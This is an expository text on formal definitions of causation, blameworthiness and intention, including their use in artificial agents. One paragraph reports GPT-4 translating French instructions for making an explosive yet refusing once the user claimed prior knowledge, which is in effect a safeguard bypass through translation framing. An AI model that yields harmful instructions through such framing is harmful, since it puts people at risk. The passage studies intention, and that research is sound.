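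Halpern admits that the formula is naive. Suppose one person controls 8 votes, another controls 3, and both back the winner. If each has to cast all their votes for the same candidate, the second person's votes can't affect the result, so that person's degree of responsibility is 0. If they can split their votes, the degree is 1/2, because the first person might have split 4 to 4. It would still be 1/2 if the first person had 1,000 votes and the second had one. Halpern suggests giving the variables different weights, or using the fraction of possible changes that would make a vote decisive. With 8 and 3 votes, three of the eight possible changes would make the second person's votes decisive, so the degree would be 3/8.

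The degree of responsibility takes no account of what anyone knew. To include this, Chockler and Halpern define a degree of blame, which is the degree of responsibility the agent should expect given their epistemic state, meaning their probabilities before acting:

degree of blame = Σ Pr(situation) × degree of responsibility in that situation

Suppose Ada thinks there is a 1 in 20 chance that the drain is blocked. Her degree of responsibility for the flood will be 1 if it is blocked and 0 if it isn't, since there will then be no flood. Her degree of blame is therefore 0.05. Someone who had read the red tag might put the chance at 0.95, which would make Ada's degree of blame 0.95. The formula works with either estimate, so a court can use what Ada believed (subjective foreseeability) or what she should have believed (objective foreseeability).

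Chockler and Halpern's best-known example is a firing squad of ten excellent marksmen. One rifle has live bullets and the others have blanks, and nobody knows which is which. All ten fire and the prisoner dies. The marksman with the live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10.

So nine marksmen have some degree of blame for a death they did not cause. A marksman who was wrongly certain that he had the live bullets would have a degree of blame of 1 and a degree of responsibility of 0. Under this formula, blame requires only that an agent thought they might cause the harm, not that they did cause it. This fits poorly with the ordinary idea of blame for an outcome and conflicts with Driver's causal requirement.

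The formula also ignores motive. If Ada knows the drain is blocked, her degree of blame is the same whether she hates the neighbour or just wants a clean tank. Chockler and Halpern left out intentions and alternative actions deliberately, and say that a moral judgement would need both. (A later measure, the degree of blameworthiness, does compare an act with its alternatives.)

### Adding what is normal

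An assassin decides not to poison a victim's coffee. A bodyguard, unaware of this, puts an antidote in it. The victim drinks the coffee and survives. Few people would say that the antidote caused the survival, since there was no poison. But the victim survives if the assassin withholds the poison or the bodyguard adds the antidote. This is the same equation as for the two valves, so any definition that uses only the equations must treat the bodyguard like Ada. Under CNESS and the 2005 Halpern-Pearl definition, the antidote is a cause of the survival, and under the 2015 definition it is part of a cause.

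Halpern (2008), in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, concluded that causation involves more than structural equations, and added information about what normally happens. In a later version, the modeller ranks possible worlds by how normal they are, where "normal" covers what is right as well as what is frequent, as in Hitchcock and Knobe's account. An imagined world can show that something is a cause only if that world is at least as normal as the actual one. To show that the antidote mattered, we have to imagine a world with poison and no antidote. The poison makes that world less normal than the actual one, but the missing antidote makes it more normal, so the two worlds can't be ranked against each other. The imagined world therefore fails the test, and the antidote is not a cause.

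The same method counts Ben's omission as a cause of the flood, but not the omissions of passers-by who could have cleared the drain. In Halpern's example, a hospital doctor forgets to treat a patient, and 99 other doctors, who were never assigned to the patient, don't treat him either. A world in which the assigned doctor gives the treatment is more normal than the actual one, but a world in which an unassigned doctor steps in is not, so only the assigned doctor's omission counts as a cause.

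The method gives roughly the same answer as the participants in Knobe and Fraser's missing-pens study. The professor's act and the assistant's are both but-for causes. A world in which the professor obeys the rule is more normal than the actual one, so his act remains a cause. If assistants normally take pens, a world in which this assistant takes none is less normal, so the assistant's act no longer counts as a cause. But if assistants are merely allowed to take pens, the two worlds may be equally normal, and the assistant's act remains a cause. The method also can't reproduce the participants' graded ratings, because it can only keep a cause or remove it.

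It fails to reproduce Icard, Kominsky and Knobe's finding that breaking a rule makes someone seem *less* of a cause when either act would have been enough. With two valves, the analyst has to imagine both shut, whether testing Ada or Cleo as the cause. If Ada broke a rule and Cleo could equally well have left her valve shut, that imagined world is more normal than the actual one. Ada therefore counts as much of a cause as she would if she had broken no rule.

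Halpern worries that ranking possible worlds by normality gives modellers too much freedom, since they can remove almost any cause by choosing a suitable ranking. Psychological research and legal standards limit that freedom somewhat. If a machine uses moral rules to rank the worlds, it has to identify who broke a rule before it can decide who caused the harm.

### Choosing the variables

Even without normality, the verdict depends on what the modeller includes. When Ben goes on reading and the other button jams, the plant explodes because at least one button stays up. If the model has a variable for the jam, Ben's failure to press his button is part of a cause under Halpern's definition, just as it would be if Dora had ignored her button. If the modeller treats the jam as part of the background, pressing Ben's button would change nothing, so his failure is not part of a cause. The modeller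 therefore decides whether a working button is a relevant alternative.

Sartorio suggests that the cause is that at least one button stayed up. The Halpern-Pearl definition excludes this either-or fact because it allows only single facts and facts joined by "and" as causes. Halpern and Pass's more abstract version removes that limit.

Which events count as causes can also depend on the range of values each variable can take. Suppose one company dumps 100 kilograms of pollutant in a river, another dumps 60, and 80 are enough to kill the fish. Under the 2015 definition, only the first company is a cause. Under the earlier versions, the second is also a cause if the first could have dumped, say, 50 kilograms, but not if the first could only have dumped 100 or nothing.

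Halpern sees this dependence on the model as an advantage, because it shifts the argument to which model describes the situation better. After a drunk 18-year-old dies on a sharp bend, a road engineer may include a variable for the bend and a politician one for the drinking age, and each learns something useful. That is reasonable when the aim is to prevent the next accident, but less so when the aim is to blame someone, because whoever builds the model decides who can be a cause.

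### The cost of an exact answer

AC2 requires the program to search for a suitable set of facts to freeze. With 30 other variables there are about a billion sets to try, and each new variable doubles the number. Halpern proved that deciding whether a single fact is a cause under the 2015 definition is NP-complete, which means that no known algorithm solves every large case quickly. The problem is even harder under the earlier versions of the definition.

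According to *Searching for Actual Causes* (Reyd, Diaconescu and Dessalles, 2025), practical exact methods handle only yes-or-no variables and need the complete equations. The paper's alternative builds up combinations of changed and frozen facts one variable at a time, keeping only the most promising combinations at each step. It can work with a simulator instead of equations, and with variables that have more than two values. But it can miss causes, and someone has to write a rule for each problem for which combinations look promising.

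Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues (2026), in *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation*, use random sampling. Their example is a bank that checks credit scores only for men and rejects everyone else. Alice, who has bad credit, applies and is refused. Neither her gender nor her credit is a but-for cause, because a man with her credit would also have been refused, and so would a woman with good credit. However, Alice never failed a credit check. If the analyst holds that fact fixed and makes her a man, she gets the loan, so her gender is a cause. SHAP, a popular tool for scoring how much each input affects a model's prediction, tends to divide responsibility about equally between her gender and her credit.

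AC2 is met if just one set of frozen facts reveals such a dependence. Urbaniak and colleagues instead estimate how strongly the outcome depends on a factor, averaged over many randomly chosen sets. On a synthetic model, their scores agreed with the exact theory in all ten checks, and the method worked on problems too large for an exact search to finish within an hour. Sampling can miss a dependence that only a few sets reveal, although more samples reduce the risk. The method also needs a causal model as input, and many different models can fit the same data equally well.

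## How can foresight, intention and degree of blame be computed?

A program that finds Ada's act among the causes of the flood has completed only one step of the Path Model. It still has to determine what she intended, what she could have foreseen and whether she could have prevented the flood. In *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018) use structural causal models to address these later questions. They treat causation, blameworthiness and intention as separate parts of moral responsibility.

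### Foreseeability as a probability

Standing at the valve, Ada doesn't know which situation she is in. Her epistemic state lists the situations she considers possible, with a probability for each, and how much she values every possible result. Each situation combines a causal model with a context, so she can be unsure both how the pipes connect and whether the drain is blocked today. Suppose she considers three:

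- The drain is blocked, and the cellar will flood only if she opens the valve (0.5).
- Heavy rain will flood the cellar whatever she does (0.1).
- The drain is clear, there is no heavy rain, and the cellar will stay dry whatever she does (0.4).

To find how likely a flood is if Ada opens the valve, the program makes that intervention in each situation and adds up the probabilities of the situations where the cellar floods. This gives 0.6, compared with 0.1 if she waits for someone to inspect the drain.

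These are Ada's own estimates, and they may be careless. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner give the example of a doctor who honestly believes that a drug is safe because he was too lazy to read the warnings sent to him. A patient with a heart condition takes the drug and dies. They would judge the doctor by the probabilities he would have assigned if he had read the warnings. The mathematics works with either these probabilities or his actual ones, as it does for Chockler and Halpern's degree of blame.

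### The degree of blameworthiness

The first part of the calculation is how much more likely Ada made the flood by opening the valve than by waiting:

δ = P(flood if she opens) − P(flood if she waits) = 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5

If waiting had made a flood more likely, δ would be 0.

The second part is what the alternative would have cost her. Suppose Bob could have saved Tom only by giving up his own life. Bob does nothing and Tom dies. Here δ is 1, the highest possible value, yet hardly anyone would blame Bob. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore reduce δ according to the extra cost of the alternative, which can include effort, time, distress and danger:

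degree of blameworthiness = δ × (N − extra cost) / N

N is a number larger than the cost of any available action. If waiting costs Ada 2 more than opening the valve and N is 10, her degree of blameworthiness is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. If N is 100, it rises to 0.49, because a larger N gives costs less weight. The theory doesn't supply a value for N, and its inventors admit that the choice is somewhat subjective.

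When there are several alternatives, the program calculates a degree of blame for each and keeps the highest. Suppose Ada could also have put a barrier round the cellar, which would have kept out both the rain and the tank water but cost 5 more than opening the valve. That alternative gives 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, so her degree of blame stays at 0.4, even though the barrier would have been better at preventing the harm.

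The degree of blame is always for a particular outcome. If someone doesn't pull a lever and six people die, δ can differ between the deaths. If pulling the lever would have cut the sixth person's risk of death to 0.2 but the other five would have died anyway, δ is 0.8 for the sixth death and 0 for each of the others. A prosecutor similarly decides which deaths to include in a charge.

### Why causation needs a separate test

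The formula uses only information from before Ada acts. So if she opens the valve and the drain turns out to be clear, her degree of blameworthiness for a flood is still 0.4, although there is no flood. It is also 0.4 if her water drains safely and rain floods the cellar, even though she didn't cause that flood.

A program that used this number alone would therefore blame people for harms they did not cause. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner avoid this by testing for actual causation separately. They describe blameworthiness as purely prospective and causation as purely retrospective, and compare this distinction with Cushman's finding that judgements of wrongness depend mainly on the agent's mind while punishment also depends on what happened. Because the number doesn't depend on the outcome, an artificial agent can calculate it while still deciding what to do.

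The degree of blameworthiness can also be 0 for someone who intentionally caused a death. If Sam had been certain that Jack's device would make him kill the mayor anyway, he would have thought that his choice made no difference to whether the mayor died, so δ would be 0. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept this result for a similar case, partly because nobody could reasonably be so certain. But Sam is a murderer, and it is odd for his degree of blameworthiness to depend on how confident he was in the device.

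### Intention as the reason for a choice

The degree of blameworthiness does not take motive into account, and neither does Chockler and Halpern's degree of blame. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner distinguish spite from a wish for a clean tank by asking whether Ada would still have a reason to open the valve if the flood no longer depended on her doing so.

The program fixes an outcome at the value it would have if the agent performed the action. It then checks whether some alternative has become at least as good for the agent as the action. If so, the agent intended to affect that outcome. Suppose the cellar will flood whatever Ada does. If she opens the valve because of a grudge, staying at home is now at least as good for her, so she intended to affect whether the cellar flooded. If she only wants a clean tank, she still has to open the valve, so she didn't intend to affect the flooding.

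Some people act for two reasons, either of which would be enough, so the program also tests sets of outcomes and keeps only the smallest sets that remove the reason to act. A further condition identifies the intended result as the best one the agent thought possible. For example, if a patient dies in a risky operation, the surgeon intended to affect whether the patient lived, but intended the patient to survive.

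In the basic trolley case, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pulls a lever, which diverts it to a side track where it will kill one man. If each death counts as −1, pulling the lever gives −1 and leaving it gives −5. If the program fixes the man's death, so that he dies either way, leaving the lever gives −6, which is still worse than pulling it, so the agent didn't intend his death. If the program instead fixes the survival of the five, leaving the lever gives 0, which is better than pulling it, so the agent intended to save them.

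In the loop case, the side track rejoins the main track ahead of the five people, who survive only because the trolley hits the man and stops. People typically find pulling the lever less permissible here. Suppose the model has separate variables for the trolley hitting the man, the man dying and the trolley stopping. If the collision is fixed to happen whether or not the agent pulls the lever, leaving the lever is as good as pulling it, so the agent intended the trolley to hit the man. But fixing only the man's death doesn't stop the trolley, so the agent didn't intend his death. If one variable covers both the collision and the death, the agent did intend the death.

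Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner think the combined variable is appropriate for someone who can't imagine the collision without the death. Still, it is uncomfortable that an agent may not count as intending a death if the modeller describes the events in finer detail.

Which results count as intended also depends on which alternatives the program compares the action with. Suppose a man takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. He intended both results if the alternative was having no job, but only to impress her if it was another job at the same pay.

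The definition can handle the deviant case in which Ada, on her way to flood the cellar, trips and falls against the valve. An action counts as intended only if the agent had at least one other option, and Ada had no other option once she was falling.

### Later work on artificial agents' intentions

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) builds on Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition of intention and corrects two faults in it. Its main example is an algorithm that recommends videos to maximise viewing time. The best possible result is that the user falls asleep with the app running, but the algorithm can't influence whether this happens. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner take the intended result to be the best possible one, so their definition implies that the algorithm intends viewing only when the user is asleep. The definition wrongly includes a result that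 the algorithm can't affect and excludes the ordinary viewing that explains its choices.

Ward and colleagues instead hold an outcome fixed only in the situations where securing it was part of the agent's reason for acting. They prove that if an agent intentionally causes an outcome, its decision is an actual cause of that outcome in the agent's own model of the world. Under this definition, an agent must believe that its decision causes an outcome in order to intend it. That belief can be wrong, so Ada can intend a flood that never happens.

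The definition has a drawback in cases of overdetermination. If Ada is certain that Cleo's tank will flood the cellar anyway, the definition implies that Ada can't intentionally cause the flood, however spiteful she is.

Both definitions also exclude foreseen side effects. Knobe's chairman would have started his programme even if the environment was going to suffer anyway, so by these definitions he didn't intend the harm. Ward and colleagues say they are defining direct intent, which in law requires wanting the result, and that the law has a separate category for side effects that are almost certain. A machine using their definition would therefore give a different answer from most of Knobe's participants.

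Researchers usually can't read an artificial agent's beliefs directly, so Ward and colleagues also propose a behavioural test of intention. They guarantee an outcome and see whether the agent changes its behaviour. In the video game CoinRun, one agent had trained on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When researchers put the coin directly in front of it, it still went to the end of the level, so collecting the coin was not by itself its reason for going there. An agent trained with coins in various places changed course.

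The test is harder to interpret for language models. OpenAI's GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that naming the explosive may have changed what the model recognised in the text, or how it weighed helpfulness against harm. It is difficult to write a prompt that guarantees one outcome without changing anything else, although this is easy to do in an equation.

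Some agents may lack the beliefs these definitions require. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) considers systems that learn by trial and error which actions bring reward, without building a model of the world. It applies a legal definition under which people intend a result if they want it, believe their action might cause it, and act because of that belief. Reward can plausibly stand in for desire, but the paper acknowledges that calling the learned habits "belief" may go too far. Such a system has no epistemic state in the sense used here, so anyone calculating its blameworthiness must supply the probabilities.

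Researchers have not agreed on a formal definition of intention. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) proposes a numerical measure, but notes that a standard textbook called trying to define intention formally "the road to hell". *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) applies Ward's definition to the design of a system, and counts an outcome as intentional if causing it is the reason for the system's architecture. This avoids the question of what the machine believes, but the intention then seems to belong to its designers.

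### Causing the harm or making it likelier

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner leave causation, blameworthiness and intention as separate results because they don't know how best to combine intention with blameworthiness. Beckers combines causation and foresight in one definition of moral responsibility for an outcome, with three conditions:

- *Control:* the agent had control over the action.
- *Causation:* the action caused the outcome.
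- *Foresight:* the agent believed that another action would have let them avoid responsibility for the outcome.

Beckers assumes that an AI system meets the control condition whenever its program is running correctly. The causal condition uses CNESS, the counterfactual version of the NESS test. The foresight condition is circular as stated because it mentions responsibility, so each theory has to specify what the condition requires.

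Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees's 2012 account of moral responsibility requires that the agent failed to minimise the probability of *causing* the outcome. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's work suggests requiring instead that the agent failed to minimise the probability of the outcome itself. The two conditions usually agree, but Beckers constructs a case in which they conflict.

Two assassins each control a switch connected to a bomb. One detonator works if only the first switch is on, another works if only the second switch is on, and a third works whenever the first switch is on. The second assassin thinks there is a 0.6 chance that the first assassin will turn on his switch.

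| Second assassin's choice | Chance that the bomb explodes | Chance that the choice causes the explosion |
|---|---|---|
| Turn the switch on | 1 | 0.4 |
| Leave it off | 0.6 | 0.6 |

If the assassin turns his switch on, he causes the explosion only when the other switch is off, because when both are on the third detonator sets off the bomb without his help. If he leaves it off and the other assassin acts, two detonators fire. One of them needed his switch to be off, so leaving it off counts as a cause. In the example, he turns it on, the other assassin does nothing, and the bomb explodes. Turning the switch on made the explosion certain and caused it, but it also minimised his chance of being a cause. Beckers's restatement of Braham and van Hees's condition therefore excuses him, which is absurd.

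The example is less damaging to Braham and van Hees's original theory, which connects people's choices directly to outcomes. Without the detonators, the model is just "the bomb explodes if either switch is on". Turning on the second switch then always causes the explosion and leaving it off never does, so he is responsible under both versions of the condition. The conflict appears only when the model includes the mechanism between choice and outcome, which a theory for machines will often need to include.

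Beckers concludes that an agent meets the condition on foresight if another action would have made the outcome less likely, or would have left the outcome equally likely but made the agent less likely to cause it.

The tie-breaker covers cases where people are certain that the harm will happen anyway. If Ada and Cleo each know that the other will flood the cellar, δ is 0 for both, so neither is responsible under a theory based only on δ. Both are responsible under Beckers's definition, because each could have avoided being a cause without making the flood more likely.

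Beckers turns this into a degree by adding the rise in the probability of the outcome to α times the rise in the probability of causing it, where α is a weight the modeller chooses. Ada and Cleo each score 0 + α × 1 = α. If the drain turns out to be clear and the cellar stays dry, they score 0 because the causal condition fails.

The degree also fits some experimental results. Suppose Cleo empties her tank every Friday and Ada almost never does. Each knows the other's habits, both empty their tanks, and either tank is enough to flood the cellar. Cleo gets the higher degree because she, unlike Ada, expected the flood to depend on her. Beckers cites a 2021 study by Kirfel and Lagnado in which people also held the person acting typically more responsible when either act was enough, but held the person acting atypically more responsible when the harm required both acts. Foresight may explain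 why unusual acts sometimes seem more causal and sometimes less.

### Dividing blame within a group

Friedenberg and Halpern (2019), in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, describe 100 fishermen on a lake where the fish will die out if at least ten of them overfish. Each believes, correctly, that at least ten others will overfish, so he does too. For each fisherman, δ and the degree of blameworthiness are both close to 0, although the group is clearly to blame.

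They solve this by first calculating the group's blameworthiness. The formula is the same, except that it compares how likely the outcome was with how likely it would have been if the group had coordinated, and the cost includes the cost of coordinating. The group's blameworthiness is therefore low if the fishermen have no common language, which makes the cost of coordinating very high, and high if they could easily have agreed on a system of fines.

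Friedenberg and Halpern then divide the group's degree of blameworthiness among its members using the Shapley value, from cooperative game theory. Each member's share is the amount they add to the group's blameworthiness when members join one at a time, averaged over every possible order. This is the only rule that meets three conditions: the individual degrees add up to the group's, a member's degree doesn't depend on their name, and a member who contributes more to every possible subgroup never gets a lower degree.

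In one example, a bill fails because it doesn't get the four votes it needs from a committee of seven. One member who voted no believed that members could put pressure on each other at some cost, and that changing her vote would cost her 2,000. Her degree of blame is about 0.073, but it would be about 0.120 if changing her vote had cost 500. A member with the same beliefs who voted yes has a degree of about 0.022, because she could have done more to persuade the others.

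The division can miss distinctions that people make. Suppose Ben and Dora both stay in the canteen, a flood is certain unless the drain is cleared, and clearing it has no drawbacks. Each gets 1/2 whether either could have cleared the drain alone or the job needed both of them, because the total is 1 and their positions are identical. In Lagnado and colleagues' team game, however, participants assigned more responsibility to players who failed when the team had needed every player to succeed.

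The requirement that members' degrees of blame add up to the group's total also conflicts with Blomberg's view that two people can each be fully blameworthy for the same act. Friedenberg and Halpern note that courts sometimes make each wrongdoer liable for all the damage, but attribute this to considerations other than blameworthiness.

*Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) uses the Shapley value to divide responsibility for a crash between two self-driving cars that approach a snowy junction without braking. If both had braked, the first would have had a 0.2 chance of failing to stop and the second a 0.6 chance, so the chance of a crash would still have been 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12. The method divides the remaining 0.88, giving 0.64 to the first car and 0.24 to the second, because the first was better able to stop.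 This captures the idea that an agent better able to prevent a harm is more responsible for it, though Mu and Najib don't claim to define moral responsibility.

### Knowing how to prevent it

Pavel Naumov and Jia Tao define blameworthiness in logic, without degrees. In their *Blameworthiness in Strategic Games* (2018), a person or group is blamable for an outcome if it happened and they had a strategy that would have prevented it. That is too harsh on someone who couldn't have identified the strategy, so their *Knowledge and Blameworthiness* (2018) adds the condition that they knew what it was.

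In one example, a self-driving truck's brakes fail as it approaches a junction. The driver of a car can avoid the truck by either speeding up or slowing down, but which one works depends on the truck's speed, which she doesn't know. She slows down and they collide. She isn't blamable, because she had a strategy that would have worked but didn't know which one. A self-driving car that had received the truck's exact speed by radio would be blamable for the same choice.

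B_C φ means that group C is blamable for φ. It is true if φ is true and C had some combination of actions that would have prevented φ in every situation C could not tell apart from the real one. Requiring prevention in every such situation is very demanding, so degrees of blame handle ordinary risks better. For example, Ada could have cut the risk of a flood from 0.6 to 0.1, but in one of the situations she considered possible, rain floods the cellar whatever she does. Her only options were opening and waiting, and neither was sure to prevent a flood, so she isn't blamable at all under this definition.

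The definition doesn't mention causation but is closely connected to it. In *Causes and Strategies in Multiagent Systems*, Kerkhove, Alechina and Dastani (2025) translate causal models into games. They prove that a group's actions are a cause of an outcome on the Halpern-Pearl definition if and only if the group had a strategy that would prevent the outcome when everyone else acts as the causal model prescribes. Naumov and Tao set a stronger requirement, that the strategy work whatever the others do.

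In *Duty to Warn in Strategic Games*, Naumov and Tao (2019) extend the logic to groups that knew how *another* group could have prevented an outcome. An example would be a colleague who knows about the blocked drain and says nothing to Ada. But the formula tests only what the colleague knew, not whether he had a duty to speak.

In their later paper, *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making*, Naumov and Tao (2025) study decisions for which several people share responsibility, which makes it hard to hold any one of them to account. They prove that two people can avoid this only if one of them decides alone, and that a larger group has to elect one member to decide.

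### The formulas and the Path Model

The table compares three of these approaches with the steps people follow on the Path Model.

| Step in the Path Model | Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner | Beckers | Naumov and Tao |
|---|---|---|---|
| A norm violation | User names a bad outcome | User names an outcome | User names an outcome |
| Agent causality | Separate test | Required | Outcome must occur; no causal test |
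| Eligibility for blame | Left out | Program runs correctly | Left out |
| Intentionality | Defined, but not combined with the degree | Left out | Left out |
| Justifying reasons | Only as costs of the alternative | Left out | Left out |
| Obligation | Left out | Left out | Left out |
| Capacity to act | Available actions and their costs | Available actions | A strategy sure to work |
| Foreseeability | Probabilities | Probabilities | Knowledge |

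None of the definitions follows the model's order, in which causation is judged first. An agent deciding what to do has to calculate its blameworthiness before any outcome has occurred, whereas the neighbour starts with a cellar that has already flooded. The formulas are therefore relevant to what blame requires and when people deserve it, but they can't show whether people judge causation first.

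Leaving out obligation matters most for omissions. If Ben and a passer-by both know about the blocked drain and could clear it equally easily, they get the same degree of blameworthiness, although only Ben was on duty. Friedenberg and Halpern leave legal norms to future work and suggest borrowing from the theories of causation that rank possible worlds by how normal they are. Those theories already distinguish Ben's omission from a passer-by's.

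The formulas account for justifying reasons only partly. If Ada floods the cellar to put out a fire, the modeller can count the fire damage as a cost of keeping the valve shut, which lowers her degree of blame. But in the trolley case, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner call the person who pulls the lever fully blameworthy for the one death, despite the five lives saved, and admit that others might prefer the word "responsible". Their number measures how much someone knowingly raised the chance of a death, whereas most people would also consider the five lives saved before assigning blame.

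The formulas also can't calculate what Ada *ought* to have known. If she ignores the red tag, somebody has to decide whether a careful person would have read it. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner expect people to disagree a lot about what probabilities and values a reasonable person would have.

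## How have these definitions been built into artificial agents?

Anyone applying the formulas for cause and blame must supply a causal model, probabilities and values. A working machine has to get these from sources such as its plans, past data or a log of messages. Researchers have built programs that judge what other agents did, score an action before anyone takes it, or trace a failure after it happens.

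### Judging other agents

Mao and Gratch (2012), in *Modeling Social Causality and Responsibility Judgment in Multi-Agent Interactions*, describe a program that judges others' responsibility. They developed it for a leadership training system in which a student plays a lieutenant and software plays the other soldiers. The virtual soldiers have to react to the student's decisions as people would, which includes blaming the right person.

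The program's causal knowledge is a plan, which lists actions with their preconditions, their effects, who performs them and who has authority over them. The program combines this plan with a record of what everyone did and said. It then applies rules to infer the facts that Shaver's and Weiner's theories require:

- *Cause:* whoever performs the action that produces an outcome causes it. Anyone who set up a precondition for that action assisted.
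- *Foreknowledge:* if someone tells an agent that an action will have a certain effect, the agent knows it.
- *Intention:* someone who gives an order intends people to carry it out. If they knew of an alternative and rejected it, they wanted something that only the chosen action brings about, or wanted to avoid something that only the alternative does.
- *Coercion:* a subordinate who accepts an order without having shown any willingness acts under coercion. The coercion extends to a particular outcome only if every way of obeying leads to it.

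In one exercise, a student playing a lieutenant orders a sergeant to send two squads to help another unit. The sergeant objects that this will split the force, and suggests sending one. The student repeats the order, and the sergeant passes it on to a squad leader. The program starts with the squad leader, whose action split the force. It finds that the sergeant coerced the squad leader and that the lieutenant coerced the sergeant, so it moves the blame up to the lieutenant. It rates responsibility as high if the person blamed intended the outcome, low if they didn't, and medium if the evidence is unclear. It then multiplies responsibility by how bad the outcome was to get the intensity of blame.

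The program also concludes that the lieutenant *intended* to split the force, because the split is the only effect in its plan that results from sending two squads but not from sending one. This is doubtful, since the lieutenant may have wanted to give the other unit more help and accepted the split as a drawback. The program can't infer that reason because the plan doesn't list "more help" as an effect.

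Mao and Gratch tested the inferences on 48 people, using four versions of Knobe's story about the chairman. Agreement between the software and the participants averaged 0.73 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The software did less well at dividing blame, because it picks one main culprit. When the vice-president could choose between two programmes, the software blamed only her. Participants rated her blame at 5.20 out of 6, but they also rated the chairman's at 4.13.

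In a second test, 27 people judged versions of the firing squad in which only one of ten marksmen has live bullets. When nobody had ordered the shooting, 19 participants blamed all ten marksmen, and the program gave the same answer. When a commander had ordered it, the most common answer was to blame the commander alone, which was also the program's answer. Mao and Gratch count this as a failure for Chockler and Halpern's degree of blame, which assigns some blame to the marksmen too. But that formula gives the commander 1 and each marksman 1/10, so it also assigns the commander far more blame than any one marksman. It would have been fairer to ask participants how much blame each person deserved.

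The program blames an agent who either caused the outcome or meant to cause it, so it blames the nine marksmen with blanks. Most participants agreed with this apparent case of blame without causation. However, some of them explained that the marksmen had decided as a group, so these participants may not have thought that nine individuals deserved blame for a death they hadn't caused.

The algorithm examines only actions that somebody performed. Ben did not clear the blocked drain, so it would leave him out, though a later extension added a model of negligence. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) notes that the algorithm also leaves out justifications and excuses, which can reduce blame even when responsibility remains.

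### Scoring an action in advance

Malle and the roboticist Matthias Scheutz proposed in 2014 that a morally competent robot needs four things: a system of norms with the vocabulary to talk about them, moral cognition and emotion, moral decision-making, and moral communication. The questions in the Path Model belong to moral cognition. Without norms, a robot can't detect a violation, so it can't begin to ask these questions. It also needs moral communication to explain itself when someone blames it. The proposal leaves open how a robot would acquire a causal model of its surroundings.

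Designers can write the model by hand if the situation is simple enough. Kerkhove and colleagues use six yes-or-no variables to describe a car with a distracted driver and an automatic driving assistant, but a real car would need far more. In *Deep Tractable Probabilistic Models for Moral Responsibility*, Hammond and Belle (2018) therefore learn the model from records of past decisions and use it to calculate Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's degree of blameworthiness.

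Each record lists the context, the decisions and, if known, the outcome. The user can add logical constraints, for example that nobody stands on two tracks at once. The program then learns how probable each combination is and stores the probabilities in a compact diagram, which gives impossible combinations a probability of zero. Excluding impossible combinations greatly reduces the computation. In a set of trolley problems with 23 yes-or-no variables, the constraints left only 180 of more than eight million combinations.

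To find how likely an outcome would be if the agent took action *a*, the program uses the equation

P(outcome if the agent does *a*) = Σ P(outcome | *a*, context) × P(context)

The calculation finds how often the outcome follows the action in each context, then averages these rates, weighting each by how common its context is. This works only if the recorded context includes whatever influenced both the decision and the outcome. Suppose Ada usually opens the valve after seeing water run freely down the drain. If the records don't include what she saw, opening the valve will look safer than it is.

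The program also needs a measure of how much people value each outcome. Users can supply these values, or the program can estimate them from people's choices, on the assumption that people choose an option more often when they expect it to turn out better. Hammond and Belle's own data gave this assumption little support. In 7,446 records from a game about managing virtual workers, players were not noticeably happier with the results of the strategies they used most. Hammond and Belle suggest that the strategies may have made little difference to the results.

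The trolley data came from a small survey of 360 answers across 30 situations. In all 30, the learned model rated the option most respondents had chosen as the most likely. The blame scores also changed in sensible directions. In one case, 100 people are on the main track, and the people on the side track may be the agent's family. When the probability that they are family rises from 0.3 to 0.6, the degree of blame for the family's deaths after diverting the trolley rises from 0.264 to 0.554. The degree of blame for letting the 100 die falls from 0.153 to 0.110, because saving them now means a greater expected loss for the agent.

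Hammond and Belle did not ask people how much blame they would assign in these cases, so the results show that the program can predict people's choices, but not that it matches their judgements of blame. The last figure also shows a danger in learning values from behaviour, because respondents favoured their own families and the program therefore partly excuses an agent who lets 100 strangers die.

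### Tracing a failure afterwards

When several machines act in turn, an early mistake may matter only because of what the others do later. In *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021) surveyed ways of dividing blame for a team's average performance. They concluded that no method is best, because the properties people want in a method conflict. The methods they studied need a model of the team's environment and have yet to be scaled up to more agents and richer environments.

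A machine that usually works well can still cause an accident, so its average performance can't settle whether it caused a particular one. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2022) deals with particular events. It connects structural causal models to a standard mathematical description of teams whose members each see only part of the situation, and proposes a new definition of actual cause for decisions made in sequence.

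Du and Chen (2026), in *Audita*, add another problem, which is that everyone involved in an accident has a reason to dispute the log. Their system, also called Audita, works as follows:

1. Each agent signs every message it sends, cites the earlier messages it is acting on, and states what effect the message should have. The messages go into a record that nobody can alter without leaving traces.
2. After an accident, the operator defines the harm as a condition on the recorded facts, such as water in the cellar. The program follows the citations back from there.
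3. A production test removes any command whose stated effect never reached the harm.
4. The program looks for causes among the remaining messages using the 2015 Halpern-Pearl definition. Each cause gets a grade of 1 divided by the number of facts in the cause plus the number of facts held fixed.
5. The program reruns the events without the suspected cause, and reports it only if the risk of harm falls by a set margin.
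6. The program checks whether each agent breached a registered duty. It finds an agent culpable only if the agent breached a duty *and* had a part in causing the harm.

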